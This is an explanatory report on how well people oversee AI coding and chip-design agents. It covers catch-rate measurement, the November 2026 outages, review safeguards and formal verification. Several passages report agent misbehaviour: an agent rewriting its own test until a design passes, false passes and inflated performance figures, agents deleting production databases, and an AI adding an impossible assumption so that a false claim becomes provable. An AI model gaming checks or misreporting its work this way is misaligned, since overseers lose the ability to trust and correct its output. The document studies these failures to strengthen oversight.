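Chip designers describe a circuit's logic in code, so their work resembles software until a factory makes the chip. In Wang's example, an agent removes a bottleneck from a circuit and the original tests pass, but the change may alter how the circuit behaves after a reset or move the bottleneck elsewhere. A one-line edit can affect the layout of a large part of the chip, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much engineers need to recheck.

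Each kind of check is also limited in what it can show. A simulation covers only the sequences of events that somebody ran. A bounded model check looks for violations of a rule only up to a set number of steps. An unbounded proof can cover every case in the model, but it cannot show that the rule is the right one. Wang warns that when an agent misreads a requirement, its tests and AI reviewers can repeat the error, as they can in software. The most dangerous case, in Wang's view, is an agent that keeps changing its own test until the design passes.

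*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) reports false passes in the work of an agent that took an analogue circuit from a functional model to final sign-off checks without human help after the first prompt. One logic block passed the comparison between layout and circuit diagram although it lacked connections, and an error in using one tool made a performance figure look too good. Independent recalculation, repeated verification and checkpoints caught these errors, but any errors the checks missed would not appear in the paper.

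In another case, one version of the circuit used output weights derived from the test results. A real chip could not obtain these weights without calibration, so the human supervisor rejected them and evaluated the design in the same way as the others. A reviewer who looked only at the score, without knowing how a real chip works, would have had no reason to object.

Vendors claim much larger productivity gains than these studies support. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, claims that agents made one selected workflow up to 50 times faster, and its competitor Cadence also claims gains on selected tasks. Wang cautions that such figures do not measure how much sooner a whole chip is ready.

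### Who answers for a structure

Engineers are more personally accountable for bridges and buildings. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that AI cannot be a moral or legal agent, so human engineers remain responsible for a design. *Could AI design a bridge?*, a blog post on the website of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, asks how liability and regulatory approval would work in practice. It suggests that clients pay more for a human partly because a human can be blamed. The possibility of blame gives engineers a strong reason to check, but it does not help them identify what the load case left out.

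Studies of AI in structural engineering have mostly tested whether it can do the calculations. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that a model was more reliable when it wrote code for a structural solver than when it answered in text. According to *Vibe Building* (2026), evaluations of structural agents usually compare the agent's output with a known answer. A real design brief has many acceptable answers, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that an engineer could safely approve an agent's design for a new bridge.

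### Earlier experiments with design teams

Researchers studied AI in engineering teams before language-model agents existed. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) had teams design truss bridges (frameworks of connected bars) and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The same research group had made this kind of change in an earlier experiment without AI. In *Data on the design of truss structures by teams of engineering students*, McComb, Cagan and Kotovsky (2018) first asked for a light, strong truss, then for one that would stand even without one of its supports.

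In the 2021 experiment, the AI improved the performance of low-performing teams before the problem changed. It hurt high-performing teams both before and after the change.

The researchers have since explained this in different ways. McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023), in *Focus and Modality*, write that the better designers became lethargic and relied too much on the AI, which resembles automation bias. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* instead describes cognitive overload and misplaced confidence. Co-author Ayush Raina writes in *Publications*, on a personal website, that the AI had learned to imitate average human designers. Average advice could well help a weak team and hold back a strong one, even if nobody became lethargic.

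Other experiments were more favourable. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) found that teams with AI help performed better and adapted better to disruptions. *Adaptation Through Communication* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared human teams with mixed teams in which AI agents had replaced two of the five members. Both kinds of team did about equally well after an unexpected change, but the mixed teams had more trouble coordinating and communicating.

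AI has also managed teams. *Automating Engineering's Ideal Manager* (Brewer, 2021) describes an experiment in which teams designed delivery drones and their routes. Half the teams had a human manager and half had an AI manager, and both chose from the same set of suggestions about how the team should work. The AI managers did at least as well as the human ones, and their suggestions backfired less often.

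These systems did much narrower jobs than current agents. None of the experiments can show how well a team would check a design that an agent produced alone.

### Which findings carry over from software

The research on complacency and rare errors came from cockpits, control rooms and radiology, so applying it to an engineer who checks brackets requires no more extrapolation than applying it to a code reviewer. Hardware teams also face the risk that the designer and the checker lack the same fact, as the pump example shows.

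The software company's percentages do not carry over to hardware design. Mandatory sign-off should make it harder for a company to release a design that nobody has examined, as the software company did with about a third of its changes, but it cannot prevent approval from becoming routine. Wang warns that agents can produce more design variants than engineers and their simulation tools can examine, but no public company records seem to show whether sign-off has become more superficial as a result.

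Engineers could plausibly lose understanding when they work with agents, but this has not been tested. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues relay a concern that designers may lose skills that routine work used to maintain. They also report that the engineer who worked step by step learned the task while supervising the agent. Working this way took more attention than delegating the whole job, and a company that buys agents to shorten its schedule may not allow the time.

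## How to measure whether oversight still works

Oversight can get much worse while the numbers of merged changes, reversed changes and incidents all stay level, because nobody can count an error until somebody finds it. A company that wants to know whether its people still catch AI errors will probably look first at figures like these, which it already collects.

Suppose that 40 errors escaped into the shop's live code last year and people discovered half of them by the end of the year. This year 80 escape, and people discover a quarter:

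last year: 40 × 0.50 = 20

this year: 80 × 0.25 = 20

The shop records 20 errors each year, but the number still undiscovered has tripled from 20 to 60. Other delivery figures have similar gaps. Output counts include both sound and faulty changes, and the merge rate can rise simply because reviewers object less. The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found could mean steady quality, slower discovery of errors, or both.

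An error of this kind stayed hidden at Microsoft for more than three months. On 12 November 2026, its email service and Teams, its messaging app, failed in over 70 countries for almost 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary report, which traces the failure mainly to a defect in a July update to its network gateway servers. Microsoft had rolled out the update worldwide over several weeks, "during which time no issues were observed". Until November, the update would have looked like a success in any count of merges, reversals or incidents. Microsoft denies that AI played any part in the outage, but an AI-written defect could stay hidden in the same way.

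### Planting harmless defects

To calculate a catch rate, a team has to know how many errors there were to catch. It can know this by planting the errors itself. A colleague adds a defect to a real change before review, records it, and blocks the change from release until someone removes the defect. Evans and colleagues did much the same when they slipped cases with known cancers into radiologists' normal workload.

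If the shop's reviewers catch 9 of 20 planted defects, their catch rate is 45%. With p as the rate and n as the number of defects, a rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 0.45 ± 0.22

or 23% to 67%. That is precise enough to show that reviewers miss a lot, but too vague to show a trend. If they caught 13 of 20 the next quarter, the rate would have risen by 20 points with a margin of error of about 30. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side takes about 95 defects, or roughly two a week for a year.

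The same exercise can measure all three factors in oversight. Say that a person opened 14 of the 20 faulty passages, noticed 9 of the defects and got 8 corrected before the merge:

14/20 × 9/14 × 8/9 = 0.70 × 0.64 × 0.89 = 0.40

Here the team loses the most at the first two steps, so a faster way to stop releases would help little. The split between those two steps is approximate, because someone can open a file without reading it.

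The result also depends on which faults the team plants. Reviewers may catch most flipped signs and still miss the errors that matter, so it makes sense to copy faults that have escaped before. For example, the shop could leave the reference number out of a different payment function. Planting too many faults would keep reviewers unusually alert and inflate the catch rate. Reviewers should know about the exercise, but not where the faults are. If managers use the results to rank people, reviewers have a reason to hunt for the planted faults or warn one another about them.

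### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A team can also estimate how many real errors remain by comparing what two reviewers found. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992) applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*.

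Suppose that reviewers A and B read the same changes separately. A finds 12 defects, B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. B therefore found half of A's defects. If B also found half of all the defects, B's 10 imply a total of 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain. With counts this small, the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from none to about nine.

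The calculation assumes that finding a defect does not make A any more or less likely to find the ones B finds. Now suppose that both reviewers start from the same AI summary, which directs them to the same parts of the code. They still find 12 and 10, but this time they share 10:

12 × 10 / 10 = 12

They have found 12 defects between them, so the estimate is zero remaining defects. If the code contains 20, 8 remain. The summary has made the review less complete while lowering the estimate of remaining defects. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would probably have this problem too. If reviewers divide up the work, with one looking at security and the other at speed, they find few of the same defects and the estimated total comes out too high instead.

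Some defects are also harder to find than others. If neither reviewer knows about the week of double payments, the calculation will almost certainly leave out the missing reference number. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) tested the method on real inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. With too few inspectors, no version of it was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows for differences in how hard defects are to find. A team with only two reviewers should keep looking if the estimate is "about 4 remain", and should never stop because the estimate is "none remain".

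### Discovery, explanation and recovery

A team can measure how long errors stay hidden by tracing each one back to the change that introduced it. The team should also record whether a reviewer, a test, a monitor or a customer found the error.

This figure can mislead when the changes are recent. Suppose people find half of all errors within a month and the other half after about six months. In December, the team knows about only the quickly found half of November's errors, so their average delay is under a month. It knows about both halves of January's errors, so their average delay is over three months. Discovery seems much faster even though nothing has changed. To compare months more fairly, the team can assess each month's changes at the same age, say six months, and calculate what share of the errors known by then were found in the first 30 days.

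To check understanding, a manager can pick merged changes at random and ask the engineer responsible to explain each one without AI. At least one question should require a prediction that somebody can test by running the code. For the shop's retry, the engineer might predict what happens if the payment goes through but the reply gets lost. The questions have to be hard enough, which the prediction questions in Balepur and colleagues' experiment may not have been. Waiting a week or two before asking also helps, because the engineer can't rely on having just read the agent's summary.

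A recovery drill measures whether people can still repair a failure. The team breaks a copy of the live system, switches off its AI tools, and times how long people take to find the cause and restore the service. Running a similar drill with the tools on shows how much the team depends on them.

Microsoft's outage suggests that such drills should include reversing changes made months ago, not only recent ones. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the usual ways of undoing a change could not quickly remove one that was several months old. Servers that came back online failed again under the waiting traffic, and engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. A team's tests can have similar gaps, as Microsoft's load tests did by concentrating on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect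 did less harm.

### Incident reports and the November 2026 outages

Public incident reports are good evidence of how oversight can fail, especially when they give a detailed sequence of events, but they don't show how often it fails. Grigorev and Crane chose to write about their deleted databases, while other people may have kept quiet about theirs. Nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without harm. Accounts of a failure also often come from the company involved, as when Amazon disputed reports about the role of AI.

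All of these problems appeared in the week from 12 November 2026. After Microsoft's failure, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for four hours, customers of several banks could not get to their money, and Apple's payment service and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down.

Many people immediately blamed AI agents for the outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on 16 November that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Others online linked the grounded flights to a new AI tool at the FAA. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) cites an estimate that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. Suspected bots also wrote many of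 the ordinary posts. During an outage at the software company Workday, they wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the rest.

Microsoft had already denied any connection. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* quotes its statement of 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft may have meant only that no agent had acted during the failure, or also that no AI had helped write the faulty code. It had not yet finished its review when it made the denial, and was still blaming a network capacity upgrade. Two days later, its preliminary report gave the fuller account involving the July update. Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has an interest in clearing them, but the report describes a specific chain of technical causes, which is better evidence than a bare denial.

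*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a different explanation that emerged later. Three people familiar with private talks told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed hurried patches for the outages. AI models had found many security flaws in their systems, and staff had tried to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them. The fixes temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

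*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. This may not be independent confirmation, since Warner's office could have learned it from the same talks. Two accounts from one source are little better than one account, just as two reviewers who rely on the same summary are little better than one reviewer. Banks also look better under this explanation, because they broke something while hurrying to protect customers rather than through carelessness.

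| Outage | Cause the organisation gave in public | Reported link to hurried patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July defect, extra traffic and reduced capacity | General claims only |
| FAA | A flood of traffic that destabilised old equipment | General claims only |
| Chase bank | An internal software bug | Warner's office and unnamed sources, about banks in general |
| Apple | A faulty internal update | General claims only |
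| NSA | No detailed public account | Warner's office and unnamed sources |

The patch explanation is plausible. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials also warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. This evidence gives reason to expect some outages from patching, but it does not show what caused any particular one. Microsoft introduced one defect in July, for example, so a rush in November cannot by itself explain it.

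Experts also disagreed. David Woods, co-author of the ten challenges paper, told Walker that organisations are "cutting out the cross checks" as they push complex systems to run faster and cheaper. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb saw an old pattern, in which one failure overloads the next system, and said it had nothing to do with writing or shipping code with AI.

Even the size of the wave of outages depends on what one counts. Gioino (2026), in *'The whole internet screams at once'*, notes that no US agency publishes a running count of outages. The nearest substitute is Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. It received 6.4 million from the United States in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number, but Microsoft's failure alone accounted for nearly 3.9 million. Four outages that week were large, with over 50,000 US complaints about one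 company in a day, but two other weeks in the past year had more large outages. Walker reports only three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, against a typical five.

Downdetector's research director thought the timing looked like coincidence, and a rough calculation supports this. Large outages average a little more than one a week. If they came independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, four or more would fall in the same week about once every nine months. Downdetector's data also show outages becoming rarer since about 2022, while AI tools were spreading. That is weak evidence that AI-written code is safe, because the data don't include causes or errors that too few people notice, such as a fault that charges a few hundred customers twice.

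Counting "AI incidents" from the week's headlines would give a different answer. Tangermann (2026) retells the Washington Sun's report on the outages under the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, though the text describes people rushing to install fixes. The same label could cover an agent that deletes a database, a reviewer who misses an error in AI-written code, or an engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice, and each needs a different remedy. If rushed fixes caused the outages, weak oversight may still have played a part, because people approved more changes than they could test. But Forlini notes that it remains unclear how far people or AI tools were responsible. A useful incident report would record who or what wrote the change, who reviewed it, and how long they had.

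### Surveys and telemetry from vendors

Surveys of many companies avoid relying on a few dramatic cases, but vendors often pay for them to promote a product. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey commissioned by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of the 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large US and British companies in July and August 2026, 81% reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. An independent research firm, Coleman Parkes, ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

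The 81% is the share of companies with at least one incident, so it is a poor measure of how often AI-assisted changes fail. If each company made 1,000 such changes in six months and one in 600 caused an incident, about 81% of companies would have at least one. If each made 10,000, a rate of one in 6,000 would give the same result. Companies of that size would probably also have had incidents linked to code that people wrote alone, but the 81% figure doesn't include that comparison.

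Other answers are partly guesswork. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, but a manager cannot know this without testing engineers' understanding. They also said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, but a single survey cannot show whether debugging took less time before AI. All the companies build critical software on complex codebases, where debugging is hardest and Undo's products are presumably most useful. Using an outside research firm makes the answers more credible, but the sponsor still has an interest in the subject.

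Telemetry, which software collects automatically, does not depend on managers' impressions. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, used records from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and reviews took 91% longer. Faros also associated AI use with 9% more bugs per developer. If the figures for bugs and pull requests describe the same teams, bugs per pull request fell by about 45%:

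1.09 / 1.98 = 0.55

A company could therefore use the same records to argue that AI made quality worse or better. Bugs per developer comes closer to measuring total harm, and bugs per pull request to measuring the risk of each change. The records come from Faros's customers, who may differ from other companies, and include only bugs that somebody found and reported.

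## Measures that keep people able to notice and correct errors

A team that knows which step of its oversight fails can choose a measure that addresses that step. For example, if reviewers never open most of the faulty files, understanding the code better will help them very little. Researchers have tested only a few measures with people, mostly outside programming. Practitioners recommend many more from experience.

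### Designing for interdependence

Coactive design starts from how people and machines depend on each other, and makes observability, predictability and directability design requirements. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) applies all three in both directions. An agent has to show what it is doing, act as the engineer expects and take direction, but it also has to interpret the engineer's signals and give warnings. Observability should help reviewers examine the agent's work and notice errors, predictability should help them decide where to look, and directability should help them correct errors in time.

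The designer splits a task into steps and asks, for each one, whether the person or AI doing it can manage alone and how a partner could help. Help is required if the step would fail without it, and optional if it would only make the work faster or more reliable.

Suppose the shop decides to store the reference number with every payment. An agent will carry out the database migration, which moves the existing records into a new table:

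| Step | Can the agent do it alone? | What the engineer can add | What the team has to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the migration script | Yes | Speed, by naming the tables involved | Predictability: the agent lists every table it will change before it starts |
| Find the programs that read the old table | Usually | Reliability, by remembering finance's monthly report | Observability: the agent lists the programs it found, so that a gap is visible |
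| Check the copied records | Usually | Reliability, by picking odd cases such as part refunds | Observability: totals before and after, and a sample of odd records |
| Choose when to run it | No, because it does not know about Saturday's sale | Required: the date of the sale | Directability: the engineer sets the time and can postpone it |
| Run it on the live database | Usually | Reliability, by stopping it if orders start to fail | Directability: the script pauses between batches, and the engineer can stop or reverse it |

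Johnson and colleagues also compare versions of the table with the roles swapped. For instance, the engineer might run the live migration while the agent watches for failed orders. They warn that each remedy can create a new dependency. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, a migration that pauses between batches needs someone available to restart it.

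The evidence for the method comes from a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Johnson and colleagues' team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. For a task that involved picking up a hose, the team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it. This kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. The team then showed the operator each step in advance, but any failure still meant starting again. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts over five runs, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

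The teams differed in many other ways, so the score cannot show how much the method contributed. The operators also gave one robot their full attention, which few engineers give to an agent. Wang and colleagues want coding agents to offer similar opportunities by pausing at important choices, instead of leaving the user to accept or reject a finished change. They note that agents still have no principled way to recognise those choices.

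### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think for themselves before they rely on a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. They followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice and an explanation straight away.

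The participants disliked the designs that helped them most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so the reviewers on a team who most need the measure might benefit least from it.

The equivalent in code review would be to spend two minutes writing down what could go wrong with a payment retry before opening the diff or the agent's summary. A reviewer who writes "the customer pays twice" will then look for whatever prevents that, even without knowing about the week of double payments. The exercise is aimed directly at noticing errors. However, choosing an ingredient is much quicker than reviewing a change, and a tired reviewer could type anything to get past the prompt, as people click through permission requests.

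### What practitioners recommend

Tavantzis and colleagues found many other measures in practitioners' writing and leave the question of which ones work to future research. The table below lists the ones most relevant to oversight and two that companies adopted after incidents.

| Measure | What it should improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Examining and noticing | More pull requests to open, review and merge |
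| Comprehension gates | Noticing | Authors' time on every change |
| Recorded design decisions | Noticing | Writing the records and keeping them current |
| Regular practice without AI | Noticing, and repairing in time | Hours of slower work |
| Routing human review by risk | Examining the most dangerous changes | Errors in changes that the team wrongly labels safe |
| Peer review for production access | Correcting in time | Delay, especially in an emergency |
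| Restricted credentials and tested backups | Correcting in time | Setup, rehearsals and blocked tasks |

To keep changes small, one practitioner has a rule never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. Agents make this harder. Wang and colleagues report that the changes agents write for a standard set of coding problems are consistently longer than the reference solutions. Small changes are also easier to reverse individually. But splitting the work can hide a fault that appears only when two parts are combined. If one pull request adds the shop's retry loop and another changes the payment function, each may look correct to a reviewer who sees only that one.

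A comprehension gate requires the author to explain a change before merging it. The practitioners in the review want authors to explain how the code handles the normal case, how it can fail and why they chose this approach. One practitioner describes an agent that quizzes developers about the code it generated and blocks them from saving it until they can explain it. At the shop, asking the author what happens when the payment company's reply gets lost could expose the double charge before a reviewer opens the change.

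An author can get past the gate by asking the agent for the answers, so a short conversation with a colleague is probably a better test than a written form. When an author explains a change poorly, Tavantzis and colleagues advise closing the gap in understanding before merging rather than rejecting the change. They also advise against using the results to judge individuals, who would then have a reason to hide what they do not understand. By the end of He and colleagues' study, developers were each opening about 44 pull requests a month, so a ten-minute gate on every one would take each developer more than seven hours a month.

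Recording design decisions preserves the reasons for them, which would otherwise be lost when an agent's session ends or an engineer leaves. At the shop, the record would need to say only that every retry must reuse the original reference number, because the payment company treats a request without it as a new purchase. The record does nothing if neither the agent nor the reviewer reads it, so a team can also check the rule with an automated test that repeats a payment and fails if the customer is charged twice.

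Practising without AI may help engineers keep their skills. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion for automated plants in 1983, that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers without an AI assistant learned a new library better than those with one, which gives some reason to expect that such practice would help. Nobody has established how many hours of practice an experienced engineer would need to stay good at debugging.

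### Routing human review by risk

A team can have people review the dangerous changes and leave the rest to tests and AI reviewers. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review says that login systems, payments, data deletion and database migrations need especially strong human ownership. Other practitioners accept a shallower understanding of short-lived prototypes.

Routing might also make reviewers more alert. In the earlier example, 8 of the 20 payment changes contained an error, compared with 10 of all 100 changes, so a reviewer who reads only payment changes encounters errors more often. If code reviewers, like radiologists, miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, this reviewer should miss a smaller share than one who reads every change.

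The method fails when the team misjudges the risk. For example, if someone shortens a time limit in a general settings file, a rule based on file names would label the change safe. But the shorter limit could make the checkout time out while payments are still processing, then charge customers again.

A team can check its labels by having people read a random sample of the "safe" changes. This takes patience. If 1% of these changes are faulty and people carefully read ten a month, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one faulty change in a given month and a 70% chance over a year:

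1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70

The effect on errors of the automatic approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied is unknown.

### Protecting live systems

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This gives a second person a chance to object before a person or agent changes a live system. Amazon has not published evidence of the rule's effect. The rule also depends on permissions that enforce it, since Kiro normally needed two people's approval but had an engineer's broader access on the day of the outage. The second person may also approve out of habit, as code reviewers do.

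Restricted credentials depend less on anyone's attention. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the orders table, a misunderstanding about which orders are real does much less damage. Backups help if the restriction fails, provided the agent can't delete them with the same credentials. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared along with his database. A team that has tested a backup by restoring the data from it knows that the copy is complete and how long recovery takes.

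No experiment has compared teams with and without these protections, but the argument for them needs less evidence because it depends on how permissions work rather than on how people behave. The protections do little about errors in work the agent is permitted to do. For example, a backup of the shop's database would not refund the customers who paid twice.

### The case for replacing human review

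Some engineers argue that human review never worked well and that most of these measures only preserve it. Some evidence supports them. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people missed a third of the faults in a short unfamiliar program even though they were looking for them. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written changes their own projects had already merged, so reviewers evidently disagree about what is acceptable. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 14%. Tests and AI reviewers also don't get tired, and a company can run them on every change.

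On this view, people should shift their effort from reading code to improving automated checks. The strongest of these checks is formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof can cover every input. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before.

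Formal verification suits language models unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model can invent nonsense while writing a proof without doing harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code. Gavran (2026) adds in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI coding creates the need for such proofs, because it leaves engineers with a gap in their understanding of their programs.

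The main objection to formal verification used to be the effort it took. Experts needed years to prove the correctness of the seL4 operating system kernel, the core that controls a computer's hardware, though it has only about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much less effort is now needed. In October, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

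The researchers started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned 239 of these into statements that the program will exit normally on every possible input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof system's checker confirmed them. The proofs cover the compiled program that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

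The Russian technology site OpenNET reports further details in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. That is too much for people to review, but they don't need to, because a proof checker verifies the proofs. While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could let a program write outside its memory. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash.

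The case against human review is convincing for this kind of error, because no reviewer can consider every input up to 64 megabytes, and people and fuzz tests had already had years to find these bugs. The proofs assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and programs that do one thing at a time, but the method is spreading to far more widely used processors. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof covering a whole program for x86 processors.

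### What people still have to judge

A retry that charges a customer twice and then exits normally satisfies every property that Claude proved about the 123 libraries. To rule out the double charge, the shop would need a different specification (the statement of what the program must do), such as:

for every order and every pattern of lost replies, the payment company takes the money at most once

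An engineer can judge that sentence far more easily than a thousand lines of code. But someone still has to think of it, and the engineer who forgot to mention the reference number might forget the sentence too.

The proof would also rest on a model, a formal description of how the program and everything around it behave. If the model wrongly assumes that the payment company ignores repeated requests, an agent can produce a valid proof that the faulty retry has the property, and customers would still pay twice. People therefore need to review the model's assumptions as well as the specification.

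*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how AI-written formal descriptions can pass checks without describing what they should. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database system, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In another study, an agent turned graduate-level mathematics into formal statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time.

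An AI model can make a false claim provable by adding an assumption when it writes the claim formally. In one example, someone gives a model the mistaken claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. The model's formal version adds that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim becomes provable. An agent under pressure to finish a proof could weaken a specification in the same way.

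Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if experts are still needed. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the benchmark problems, although the benchmark's own stricter check accepted only 81.3%. Each of those problems came with a description of what the program should do, but the shop's request left out the fact that mattered, so a model could translate it perfectly and still produce the wrong specification. Tests that an AI writes for its own code have the same weakness.

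In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved. Keles also doubts that anyone can define correctness for parts such as a user interface, where it depends partly on taste. Where a team can state precisely what code must do, it could reasonably stop reading that code line by line and spend the time on specifications. It would still need people who understand the system well enough to write those specifications and to repair it when an assumption turns out to be false.

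### When a measure cancels the speed gained

Klein and colleagues held that working jointly always takes effort to coordinate. Johnson and colleagues chose to make that effort in the robot contest, even though the rules rewarded teams for sending less data to their robots. Three of the next four teams sent less data but completed far fewer tasks.

Whether a measure is worth the time it takes depends on the errors it stops. Suppose a comprehension gate takes 15 minutes per change. If a double charge leads to 200 hours of refunds, phone calls and repairs for the shop, the gate saves as much time as it takes if it stops one such error in every 800 changes to payment code. A spelling mistake on the help page might take half an hour to fix, so there the gate would have to stop an error in every second change.

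It also matters whose time the measure takes. Say that a reviewer has ten hours a week and spends 30 minutes on each change, which allows 20 changes. Before the team had agents, it produced only 13 changes a week for each reviewer. A measure that adds 15 minutes to every review brings the total back to 13:

600 / 45 ≈ 13

The team loses the whole gain in speed, even if the agent saves hours of programming on every change. The extra 15 minutes would slow the team much less if each change's author spent them instead of the reviewer, because the agents have freed some of the author's time. The team could also keep most of the gain by adding the review time only to the riskiest fifth of changes. The average review would then take 33 minutes, and each reviewer could handle about 18 changes a week.
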